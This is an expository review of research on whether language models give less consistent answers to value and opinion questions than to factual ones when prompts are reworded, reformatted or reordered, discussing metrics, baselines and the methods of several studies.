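# Are language models less consistent about values than about facts?

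## What is compared and how consistency is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a person gives it, which is called the prompt. Developers train the model further to answer questions, but its answers depend on the prompt in ways nobody intended. Rewording a question, reordering the answer options, assigning the model a role or adding an earlier remark to the conversation can each change the answer, even when a human reader would consider the question the same. Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer across these versions, whether or not that answer is right.

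Suppose a model is asked a survey question in three wordings: "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?", "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and "Would you say that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" It is also asked a factual question in three wordings: "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" and "Would it be correct to call Canberra the capital of Australia?" It answers yes, yes and no to each set. The third answer about Canberra is wrong, as any atlas can confirm. No reference work can settle the euthanasia question in the same way, so an observer can conclude only that the wording affected the answer, and that none of the three answers alone is good evidence of a settled position. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: it counts a changed answer to a factual question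 as a failure, but for a survey question it checks only whether the answer stays the same.

The comparison matters because researchers give models political and moral questionnaires and treat the results as the models' values. That interpretation fails if rewording a questionnaire changes the results. The comparison also bears on the argument that reality corrects beliefs but not values. If that argument applies to models, their answers about values should be less stable than their answers about facts.

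### Stated values and stated facts

A stated value is the answer a model gives when asked for an opinion, a moral judgment or a political position, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. A stated fact is the answer it gives to a question that has a correct answer. Neither term implies that the model has values or beliefs. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value.

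Some questions, such as those about cultural knowledge, don't fit neatly under either heading. Kamal and colleagues classify CulturalBench-Easy, a multiple-choice test about customs around the world, as factual because it has a fixed answer key. That seems right, although the key records what people in some place commonly do or think. Contested empirical claims are harder to classify. "Does the death penalty deter murder?" has a correct answer in principle, but no answer key that both sides would accept, and a survey writer can easily include it among questions of opinion.

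Nearly everyone shares some moral rules. The answer to "Is murder wrong?" is a moral judgment, and so a stated value, but it may well be as stable as the answer about Canberra. Moore and colleagues use this contrast, treating opposition to murder as uncontroversial and opposition to euthanasia as controversial. A study that compares divisive moral questions with easy factual ones can therefore find a gap that has little to do with values as such. It may be fairer to compare a question about euthanasia with one about a fact the model has only partly learned.

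### Changes that keep the question and changes that do not

A meaning-preserving change alters the wording, spelling or layout of a question, or the labels (A, B, C or 1, 2, 3) or order of its answer options, without altering its meaning. A consistent model gives the same answer after such a change, whether the question is about a value or a fact.

Other changes may justify a new answer. A persona is a character or role that the prompt tells the model to adopt. It turns the euthanasia question into a question about what a bishop or a libertarian would reply, but it should not change the answer about Canberra, because that fact doesn't depend on who is answering. An argument may give a reason to reconsider, and a new detail, such as whether the patient has asked to die, may make it a different case. User pressure is different because a user's stated opinion, claimed authority or pushback adds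 no evidence. A model shows sycophancy when it changes its answer to agree with the user without having been given a reason.

A study has to check that a rewording keeps the meaning of the original question. If the two wordings differ in meaning, a model that answers both correctly looks unstable. For example, "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" differs from the moral question, because a person can oppose euthanasia morally without opposing its legalization. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of models that grade text, sets minimum requirements for paraphrases: both wordings must call for the same set of answers, neither may invert the question, and no answer word may stand for opposite conclusions. A reworded survey question must also fit the printed answer options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore gives the rewriting model the options along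 with the question, then uses a validation prompt to check that the options still make sense as answers.

Value questions may do worse on these checks. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge about 1,250 pairs of factual and mathematical questions that had passed an automatic filter, and they agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of the pairs. When Moore and colleagues asked fluent readers whether whole sets of value questions in German, Chinese and Japanese asked the same thing, 69% of the judgments were yes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a set offers more chances to spot a difference than a pair does. Moore and colleagues also found very few faults when they read the English questions themselves. Still, any difference in meaning among the value questions would count as inconsistency in the model.

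### Four measures

Let question $i$ have $N_i$ versions, of which $n_i(y)$ receive the answer $y$. The majority share is the fraction of versions that receive the most common answer:

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

Studies usually report its mean over all questions. The flip rate compares each changed prompt with a reference answer, normally the answer to the original wording. If $a_{i0}$ is the reference answer and $a_{ij}$ the answer to changed version $j$, then over $M$ changed prompts

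$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} \neq a_{i0}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The disagreement rate is the fraction of questions that receive at least two different answers, which is the fraction with $C_i < 1$.

Suppose a model answers yes to the euthanasia question in its original wording and in three rewordings, but no in a fourth. The majority share is 0.8, and the flip rate is 25% because one of the four rewordings gets a different answer from the original. The question counts fully toward the disagreement rate, as it would with a three-to-two split. If the original wording had received the only no, the flip rate would be 100% and the other two measures would be unchanged.

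Papers also use different names for these measures. Faghih and colleagues call the disagreement rate "non-determinism rate" and the majority share "mode share". Their "flip rate" is the chance that a question answered correctly in its original wording gets a wrong majority answer across the paraphrases. This rate requires a correct answer, so it can't be calculated for value questions such as whether euthanasia is acceptable.

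All of these measures look only at the answer that comes out on top. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out the cost: if the probability of yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the flip rate registers nothing. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two answer distributions $P$ and $Q$, does register it. It measures how far each lies from their average $A = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

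$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{A(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{A(k)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answer. If there are two possible answers and the probability of one falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.021. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 gives only 0.007, yet it counts as a flip because the model now favours the other answer. The two cases differ in their margin, which is how strongly the model favours its first answer over the next one. When the margin is small, a slight disturbance can change the answer.

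Even this measure is reported on more than one scale. Moore and colleagues use a version that compares several wordings at once, and they give its maximum for two-option questions as about 0.46. Their printed formula gives a maximum of 0.22 with natural logarithms, and the square root of that is about 0.46, so their charts probably show the square root.

### How the number of versions and options moves the result

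The disagreement rate rises quickly with the number of rewordings, even if the model's consistency stays the same. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of departing from the reference answer, the chance that five rewordings all match it is $0.95^5 = 0.77$, so 23% of questions show a disagreement. With ten rewordings, 40% do.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 5% flip rate came entirely from a tenth of the questions, each flipping half the time, the disagreement rate would be just under 10% after five rewordings and would hardly rise after that. So one cannot convert a disagreement rate into a flip rate without knowing how the flips cluster. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues averaged 4.37 to 8.44 paraphrases per question, depending on how strictly they filtered. With independent flips at 5%, that difference in the number of paraphrases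 would alone raise the disagreement rate from roughly 20% to roughly 35%.

The lowest possible majority share depends on the item's format. A yes/no item in five versions cannot score below 0.6, because one of the answers must appear at least three times. A four-option item in four versions can score as low as 0.25. Guessing would average 0.69 on the yes/no item and 0.53 on the four-option item. A model can score below the guessing level when the options change places. For example, if each of the four options appears first once, a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 0.25. Kamal and colleagues report a mean of 0.328 for survey items with reordered options, which is close to that minimum and lower than any yes/no items could score.

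Agreement can also come cheap. A model that answers yes to 90% of questions, whatever they ask, will match itself on 82% of pairs by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, correct for this with

$$\kappa = \frac{\iota - \iota_e}{1 - \iota_e}$$

where $\iota$ is the observed agreement and $\iota_e$ the agreement expected from the model's overall lean towards yes. On puzzles about who stands in front of whom, the model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 75.3% of pairs at one puzzle length, but its corrected score averaged over all lengths was 0.00. Agreement also includes pairs in which both answers are wrong.

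### The retest baseline

A model may change its answer after a rewording simply because models commonly choose each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model answers yes with probability 0.9, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 18% of the time. The retest baseline is the flip rate between runs of the identical prompt, and only flips beyond that rate can be evidence that the wording affects the answer.

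Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured consistency using clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. Across three models, 3% of decisions flipped when the researchers reran the case unchanged. When they reworded the value-laden sentences, lightly or completely, fewer than 9% flipped, so the wording accounts for at most about six percentage points. When they reversed the values in the case, 23% flipped, but that change may justify a new answer, so it would be odd to count those flips as inconsistency.

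Many studies set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, and treat the baseline as zero. This is mostly reasonable within one session. In a small check of 18 cases, *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports that repeated requests produced identical answers, even after the model was unloaded and reloaded, but that new answers did not exactly match the text of older stored responses. Answers collected on different days may therefore need a fresh baseline.

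Rerunning the same prompt is too weak a control for testing the effect of a persona or a new detail, because any edit to the text may change the answer. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a single sentence, it changed 14.1%. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the 14.9% is little evidence that gender itself affected the answers.

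### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Disagreement rates from different studies cannot be subtracted from one another, because they depend on how each study measured them. For example, one study might find a 40% disagreement rate on political questions and another 23% on factual ones. If both counted a question as a disagreement when any rewording changed the answer, and the first used ten rewordings and the second five, the model may have departed from its reference answer 5% of the time in both. The 17-point gap would then come entirely from the number of rewordings. A fair comparison runs both types of question through the same procedure, with the same answer format, number of options, number of versions, sampling and difficulty.

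Studies also differ in answer format and scoring. Kamal and colleagues require the model to pick from listed options for both value and factual questions. Faghih and colleagues let the model answer factual questions freely and grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong dates count as agreement. A model that declines every question also looks very consistent under this scheme. LLaMA-3.1 8B had a disagreement rate of 4.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but got only 0.9% of them right. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which covers seven models and twelve prompt templates, attributes much of the reported sensitivity to wording to rigid scoring that misses correct answers when they are phrased unexpectedly.

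Value and fact questions should match in options, versions and temperature, and each type should have a retest baseline.

Difficulty is the hardest property to match between factual and value questions. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1's disagreement rate was 29.7% on SimpleQA, where it answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, and 7.7% on the competition problems of MATH-500, where it answered 94.4% correctly. Some of that gap may come from the different grading labels, but consistency clearly varies too much among factual questions to give a single level to compare values with. Value questions also have no accuracy score to match on. Human disagreement is a doubtful substitute, because Chandak and colleagues found that a model's variability over repeated runs had almost no correlation with how divided 25 physicians were on the same case. The margin is probably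 a better candidate, because researchers can measure it the same way for a question about euthanasia as for one about Canberra, provided the developer gives them access to the model's probabilities.

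## Factual and value questions put through the same prompt changes

Kamal and colleagues made the most direct comparison, putting factual and value questions through the same prompt changes with the same answer format. Answers to the value questions were less consistent. On average, the most common answer accounted for 84.9% of the versions of a factual question and 78.7% of the versions of a value question. Most of that six-point gap comes from changes to the layout and answer options rather than the wording, and its largest component is hard to interpret.

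### Six question sets and seven kinds of change

The factual questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, ARC, a set of school science questions, and CulturalBench-Easy. The value questions came from the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements rated by degree of agreement, ValueBench, which measures value orientations, and the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes. Models from the Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Mistral families answered the questions. In every prompt, the model had to pick exactly one labelled option. The temperature was 0, so random sampling should explain little of the result.

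Three of the seven kinds of change affect presentation. Format variation alters spacing, capitalization, separators and layout. Label substitution replaces A, B, C and D with numbers, Roman numerals or symbols. Option shuffling reverses, rotates or swaps the options.

The other four changes alter the wording. Lexical substitution replaces some words with near synonyms, and spelling noise adds small typing errors. The changes Kamal and colleagues call "paraphrase" and "logical equivalent" both rewrite the instruction that tells the model how to answer and leave the question unchanged. The scores for these two changes therefore don't measure how a model responds when someone rewords the euthanasia question.

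For each question, model and kind of change, they calculated the majority share. The table gives the means, and each gap as a proportion of the sum of all seven gaps.

| Kind of change | Factual | Value | Gap | Share of summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 | 36% |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 | 30% |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 | 13% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 | 11% |
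| Spelling noise | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 | 5% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 | 3% |
| Lexical substitution | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Mean of all seven | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 | |

### Where the gap comes from

The overall means weight the seven rows equally, however common each kind of change is in practice. The seven gaps add up to 0.435, and option order, format and labels account for 0.344 of that, or 79%. With only those three changes, the means would have been 0.728 and 0.614, a gap of about 11 points. With only the four changes to wording and spelling, they would have been about 0.939 and 0.917, a gap of just over two points. So the size of the gap depends heavily on which changes a researcher includes.

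The two groups of changes look more alike when the gap between factual and value questions is measured as a proportion. Over all seven changes, 15.1% of the versions of a factual question get an answer other than its most common one, compared with 21.3% for a value question, which is about 40% more. Over the four wording and spelling changes, the figures are 6.1% and 8.3%, a little over a third more. The gap in percentage points is bigger for changes to presentation partly because those changes alter the answers to both kinds of question more often.

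Among the changes to wording, replacing words with synonyms produces almost no gap between the two types of question, while paraphrasing the instruction produces a gap of five points. One possible reason is that paraphrasing an instruction is more likely to change the task in a survey. "Choose the correct answer" and "Choose the best answer" mean the same thing for a question about Canberra. But if the question is about euthanasia, "Choose the option you agree with" may differ from "Choose the most reasonable option", since the first calls for an opinion and the second for an assessment of opinions. Kamal and colleagues print no examples of their paraphrases, so readers can't check whether any of them changed the task in this way.

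### The problem with the option-order scores

Option order shows the largest gap, but it is also the least trustworthy row of the table, because the gap's meaning depends on whether researchers score the content of the model's choices or their letters. Suppose the euthanasia item offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and appears in four orders, so that each option takes each position once. A model that chooses "agree" every time is perfectly consistent, and its majority share is 1 if the researchers compare content. If they compare letters, its majority share is 0.25, because it has answered A, B, C and D once each. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.25 by content and 1 by letter.

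Kamal and colleagues say they mapped substituted labels back to their original meanings and kept track of the correct answer during shuffling "when one exists". They do not say whether they mapped shuffled survey options back to their content, and they do not link to code that would show this.

There are three possibilities, and they lead to very different conclusions:

- If they compared content for both types of question, the gap is a real difference in consistency.
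- If they compared content for factual questions and letters for survey questions, the two scores measure different things and the gap means little.
- If they compared letters for both, a low score would be a sign that the model was following the content of the options, and the value answers would be the more stable ones.

The method is surely meant to compare content throughout. If it does, a mean majority share of 0.485 implies that the models got at most 48.5% of the shuffled factual questions right, because the most common answer to a question must appear at least as often as the correct one. Guessing among four options gets 25%. A score below 50% seems low for instruction-tuned models on tests that include school science, although small models with a strong preference for one position could score that low. Kamal and colleagues report no accuracy figures to compare it with. Strong order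 effects on factual questions have been reported before. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reports notable sensitivity in both GPT-4 and the earlier InstructGPT on MMLU subjects such as chemistry and law.

Even if the scoring was right, the value score of 0.328 is so close to the minimum that the true difference in sensitivity could be larger than the measured one. The number of orders isn't given either, but it can't have been three for every item, since the minimum would then be 0.333.

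Survey options also usually form a scale. Shuffling four city names still gives an ordinary list, but shuffling an agreement scale can produce "agree, strongly agree, strongly disagree, disagree", an order no survey would use. Shuffling may therefore be a stranger change for value questions than for factual ones, even though every option keeps its meaning.

The scale also affects the other six rows. A model that moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" has stayed on the same side of the issue, but this counts as a changed answer, just like a move from Canberra to Sydney. If many of the changes on value questions are like this, merging the options into "agree" and "disagree" would shrink the gap. Kamal and colleagues do not report that calculation.

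Excluding option order, the means are about 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for value questions. This 4.6-point gap is probably the best single figure to take from the experiment. Nearly half of it comes from format variation (changes to spacing, capitals and layout), where the letters keep their meanings and the scoring problem doesn't arise. The 13-point gap under format variation is the experiment's strongest evidence that value answers are easier to disturb, subject to the reservation about neighbouring options.

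### The statistical tests and the four models

Kamal and colleagues tested the gap with a regression that predicts whether each version of a question receives that question's majority answer and accounts for repeated use of the same question. The test statistic for question type is 256.0 with one degree of freedom ($p \approx 10^{-57}$), far too large to be explained by chance in which questions they used. The size of the gap also varies with the kind of prompt change (test statistic 175.4, six degrees of freedom).

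These tests don't account for the choice of question sets. With only three sets of each type, a peculiarity of one or two could look like a difference between facts and values. Kamal and colleagues warn that their three value sets are not interchangeable, because they differ in wording, scale design and social meaning.

They also tested each question set separately to see how much consistency varied among the seven kinds of prompt change. The test statistics were larger for each of the three value sets than for any of the three factual sets, and they take this as evidence that prompt changes affect value questions more. But all six statistics match, to three decimals, those reported in an appendix for Gemma alone. Either the main results describe only Gemma, or they copied the wrong numbers into a table.

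The appendix supports the pattern for three of the four families. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, every value set has a larger statistic than every factual set. Qwen is the exception. Its statistic is 1,006.5 on ARC, a factual set, compared with 587.7 on the World Values Survey, 502.8 on ValueBench and 172.6 on the Political Compass Test. The last of these is lower than Qwen's statistic on any factual set.

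The statistic measures how unevenly the seven changes affect a question set, so it doesn't show that Qwen is less consistent about science than about politics. A model that was equally unstable under all seven would score close to zero. The statistic also grows with the number of questions, which Kamal and colleagues don't report. They state that value questions were less stable for all four families, though by different amounts, and the statistics can't disprove that. But the Qwen results do undermine the claim that prompt changes generally have their largest effects on value questions.

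It is also unclear exactly which models Kamal and colleagues tested, because they identify the models only by family, which they list as a limitation. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, all stored at reduced numerical precision. If the later experiment used similar models, its results describe small open models that are much less capable than the best models of 2026.

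### Are the factual questions simply easier?

Kamal and colleagues suggest that a fixed answer constrains the model on factual questions, while on value questions it may treat the wording, labels or order as cues about how to respond. A simpler explanation is that many of the factual questions were easy for the models, while the survey items had only small margins between answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't match the two types of question on difficulty or margin. Consistency also depends on which value questions are asked. Moore and colleagues found models more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones.

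Two older studies are useful here because they include facts that models often get wrong. *Reliability Check* (Khatun and Brown, 2023) gave 1,268 statements to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 series, and forced it to answer yes or no at temperature 0. The reference prompt asked, "Is this true?" One alternative asked whether the statement was true in the real world, another asked the model to judge it as a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge, and the third presented it as the user's own view ("I think..."). The table shows how often each alternative flipped the answer in four of the study's six categories.

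| Category (number of statements) | "In the real world" | "Scientific knowledge" | "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (180) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Stereotypes (144) | 2.8% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Controversies (389) | 5.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Misconceptions (120) | 13.3% | 18.3% | 15.8% |

Averaged over the three alternatives, 5.6% of answers flipped for facts, 8.2% for controversies and 15.8% for misconceptions. Like facts, misconceptions have correct answers. One misconception is the claim that astronauts appear weightless because they are too far from the Earth to feel its gravity. The model was also wrong far more often on misconceptions (26% of answers) than on facts (8%). So it was consistent about the statements it handled well, and not about every statement with a correct answer.

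The "Controversies" category mixes moral claims, such as the claim that government surveillance is unethical, with empirical ones, such as the claim that long exposure to sunlight is healthy. Khatun and Brown also collected some of their "facts" by asking GPT-3, a model closely related to the one tested, to list them. These facts were presumably easy, which would make the model look more consistent on factual questions.

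Some of the alternative wordings also change the meaning. An appeal to scientific knowledge sets a standard of evidence that many opinions can't meet. "I think" is a form of user pressure, and there are separate comparisons of facts and opinions under such pressure. "In the real world" comes closest to preserving the meaning, and its rates are 5.0% for facts and 5.9% for controversies. With so few statements, that difference could easily be due to chance.

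"Is this true?" is also an odd question to ask about a value. When Khatun and Brown presented the statement that universal healthcare should be available to all, the model answered no, on the grounds that it is not currently available to all. It had treated a claim about what should be the case as a description of current conditions. If the answer to such an item flips, the model may have switched between these two readings, in which case the flip is weak evidence of how firmly it holds a position on healthcare.

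The other study used open-ended answers. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions and kept the paraphrases that passed an automatic quality check. Eleven models answered the questions. For every answer, a language model wrote a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that the answer appeared to follow. The consistency score is based on how similar in meaning these rules are across versions of the same question.

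Bonagiri and colleagues then applied the same procedure to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The nine models that appear in both sets of results score an average of 0.379 on the moral questions and 0.379 on TruthfulQA. Scoring the moral answers directly, without the rules, gives a similar average of 0.369. These models answered only 26% to 57% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so this is again a comparison with difficult facts, and it shows little sign of a gap.

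I would be easy to make too much of that tie, because the score is a crude one.

The consistency score correlates at 0.59 with human judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing, so it accounts for only about a third of the variation in those judgments. Each model's scores on the two sets never differ by more than 0.016, which suggests that the score partly reflects how a model writes. The score also depends to some extent on the material, since the same nine models average only 0.298 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense continuations of everyday scenes. The models are also old and small, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters.

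Neither study is good enough to overturn Kamal and colleagues' result, but together they make it doubtful that the gap in consistency between value and factual questions would remain if the factual questions were harder.

### No comparison on current frontier models

No study appears to have tested the frontier models of 2026 on both factual and value questions with the same changes to wording, format or order. Recent studies cover one type of question or the other. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 26 models and found newer ones more consistent on an MMLU subset about statistics, but none of their six benchmarks includes value questions. If consistency on value questions has risen at a different rate, the gap measured on older models is out of date and could now be wider or narrower.

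*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also used only questions with correct answers, but its results suggest that the answer format affects how much prompt changes matter. When models could produce only one token (a word or part of one), adding a single irrelevant word, such as "banana", to each question lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59.1% to 45.9% and that of GPT-5-nano from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Kamal and colleagues used only forced choice, so their scores may exaggerate how unstable answers to both types of question are in ordinary use, and it is unknown whether they do so equally for both.

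*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) covers five recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each judged ten moral scenarios in two wordings, with and without extended reasoning, and gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of them. With only ten pairs, these high rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about 2,500 independent pairs each of factual and value questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 6% and 8%. Kamal and colleagues found a gap of about that size for wording and spelling. The 10,000 moral questions that Bonagiri and colleagues paraphrased would be more than enough for the value side.

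## How often factual answers change when the question is reworded

Studies that test only factual questions are larger than those that compare facts with values, and some paraphrase more carefully, so they give a better baseline for judging consistency on value questions. When Faghih and colleagues reworded factual and mathematical questions, GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on 8% to 30% of them, depending on the test. Much of the difference between tests comes from whether the model could answer the questions in the first place.

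### Early tests with fill-in-the-blank sentences

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar models, which predict a missing word in a sentence. Their test, ParaRel, has about nine phrasings for each of 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or the network that first showed a series. A model might have to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The model could choose only among answers that occur for that relation, which made the task easier.

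Consistency here means the percentage of pairs of phrasings that get the same completion. It ranged from 49.8% for the weakest model to 61.1% for the best, BERT-large. It also varied widely by type of fact, with BERT-large scoring 92% on capital cities but 44% on who owns what.

Elazar and colleagues also separated the facts that a model got right in at least one phrasing from those it never got right. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on the first group and 48.1% on the second. The real difference may be larger, because a model that varies its answers has more chances to get one right by luck, which moves a fact it answers inconsistently into the first group.

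Extra training can make a model more consistent, but it can also make it less accurate. Training BERT-base to give matching completions for reworded prompts raised its consistency from 58.2% to 64.0%. Without the part of the training that maintained ordinary word prediction, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022), a follow-up study, found even lower consistency in other languages than in English. Another follow-up, *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström and colleagues, 2023), found that larger models were more consistent, but that letting a model look up documents improved consistency more than increasing its size did.

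### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models that can answer in their own words, from a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. They drew 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote each paraphrase using a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as sounding formal or casual. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that the paraphrase had the same meaning as the original and a second model found that each implied the other. The tested models answered without random sampling.

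GPT-4.1-mini judged its own paraphrases, which is a slight worry. When GPT-5 also had to approve the GSM8K paraphrases, the results for weak models hardly changed, but the proportion of questions on which GPT-4.1's usual answer differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. This drop represents only about ten questions, but the proportion also fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, so faulty paraphrases may account for about a third of the changes that strong models appear to make on GSM8K.

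The table shows GPT-4.1's results with the original filter. The mismatch rate is the percentage of questions for which the most common result across the paraphrases differs from the result for the original wording. Where the appendix gives two different figures, the table includes both.

| Benchmark | Correct in original wording | Disagreement rate | Mismatch rate | Correct in every wording | Correct in at least one |
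|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 29.7% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 21.0% | 9.1% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 15.1% | 3.1% | 87.2% or 70.0% | 96.5% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 88.1% or 84.6% | 96.5% |

These numbers are not fully consistent. If the model gets a question right in some wordings and not in others, its results for that question disagree, so the disagreement rate should be at least as large as the gap between the last two columns. On TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate is 21.0%, but the gap is 27.2 points. The most likely reason is that the disagreement rate leaves out the original wording, while the last two columns include it. This doesn't explain the two GSM8K figures, and Faghih and colleagues don't explain them either.

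The majority shares look less worrying than the disagreement rates. GPT-4.1's average majority share was 89.8% on SimpleQA, 92.8% on TruthfulQA, 94.7% on GSM8K and 97.6% on MATH-500, so about 2% to 10% of wordings got something other than the usual result. Kamal and colleagues found 6% for factual questions under changes to wording and spelling, which falls within that range, although they used different models and a different answer format.

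### Why accuracy can stay flat while answers change

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its result with the original wording on 145 of 1,040 questions. Its accuracy barely changed, from 38.3% with the original wordings to 38.4% with the most common results, because the model lost about 45 of the 398 questions it first got right and gained about 46 of the 642 it first missed. Roughly 54 more questions moved between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy.

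The gains and losses don't always cancel this closely, but average accuracy over paraphrases stayed within 7.3 points of the original accuracy for every model and benchmark. Benchmark scores are therefore of little use for judging consistency.

Faghih and colleagues interpret a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign of latent knowledge, meaning that the model has the information but fails to retrieve it reliably. They argue that a random guess would almost never be right, because there are usually thousands of possible wrong answers. But a model can narrow a question down to a few candidates without having the information to choose between them. If it had an independent 10% chance of picking the right one each time, it would be right at least once in eight wordings 57% of the time. So the 49.2% for SimpleQA probably includes some questions that GPT-4.1 can only narrow down, and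 adding wordings would raise the figure further.

### The trap of consistent ignorance

LLaMA-3.1 8B has a low disagreement rate on SimpleQA (4.2%) because it declined 95.9% of the questions, most of them in every wording. It answered about ten of the original questions correctly, but its results conflicted on six of those when the wording changed.

The next table separates the questions each model initially answered correctly from the rest. Its disagreement rates come from the same study's appendix and are higher than the overall rates above, so they are best compared only with one another.

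| Model | SimpleQA, first correct | SimpleQA, the rest | TruthfulQA, first correct | TruthfulQA, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.9% | 42.1% | 22.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 40.8% | 28.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 22.6% | 30.1% | 48.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 60.0% | 6.5% | 50.4% | 42.9% |

On TruthfulQA, the three GPT models were much more consistent on questions they first got right, as BERT-large was on ParaRel. On SimpleQA, three of the four models were less consistent on questions they first got right. GPT-4o declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered 80% of them incorrectly. Because the grading again counts two different wrong answers as agreement, these results don't show that the models are steadier about obscure facts they don't know.

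Treating all wrong answers as the same can hide much of a model's inconsistency. When Faghih and colleagues instead counted each wrong number on the mathematical benchmarks as a separate answer, LLaMA-3 8B's average majority share on MATH-500 dropped from 91.7% to about 60%. GPT-4.1's dropped only from 97.6% to 96.2%, because it made few mistakes.

Models also change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the wording changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They asked each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases, with the options always in the same order. On average, models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less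 accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of −0.51).

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but they admit that this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also the most often wrong. Their accuracy figures suggest that some models nearly always pick the same position in the list of options. Four of the weakest models, from three different developers, have identical scores on all six benchmarks (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%), which would be very unlikely unless all four were nearly always picking the same position as each other. A model that always picks the second option, for example, never changes its answer when someone rewords the question, and it is right only when the second option is correct.

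For these reasons, a study should report factual consistency separately for the facts a model knows, and should say how it identified them. If a study comparing facts with values used SimpleQA for its factual questions, LLaMA-3.1 8B could look far more consistent about facts than about euthanasia only because it declined to answer the factual questions. A similar result with questions about capital cities would be better evidence that the model is more consistent about facts.

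### Does size or reasoning help?

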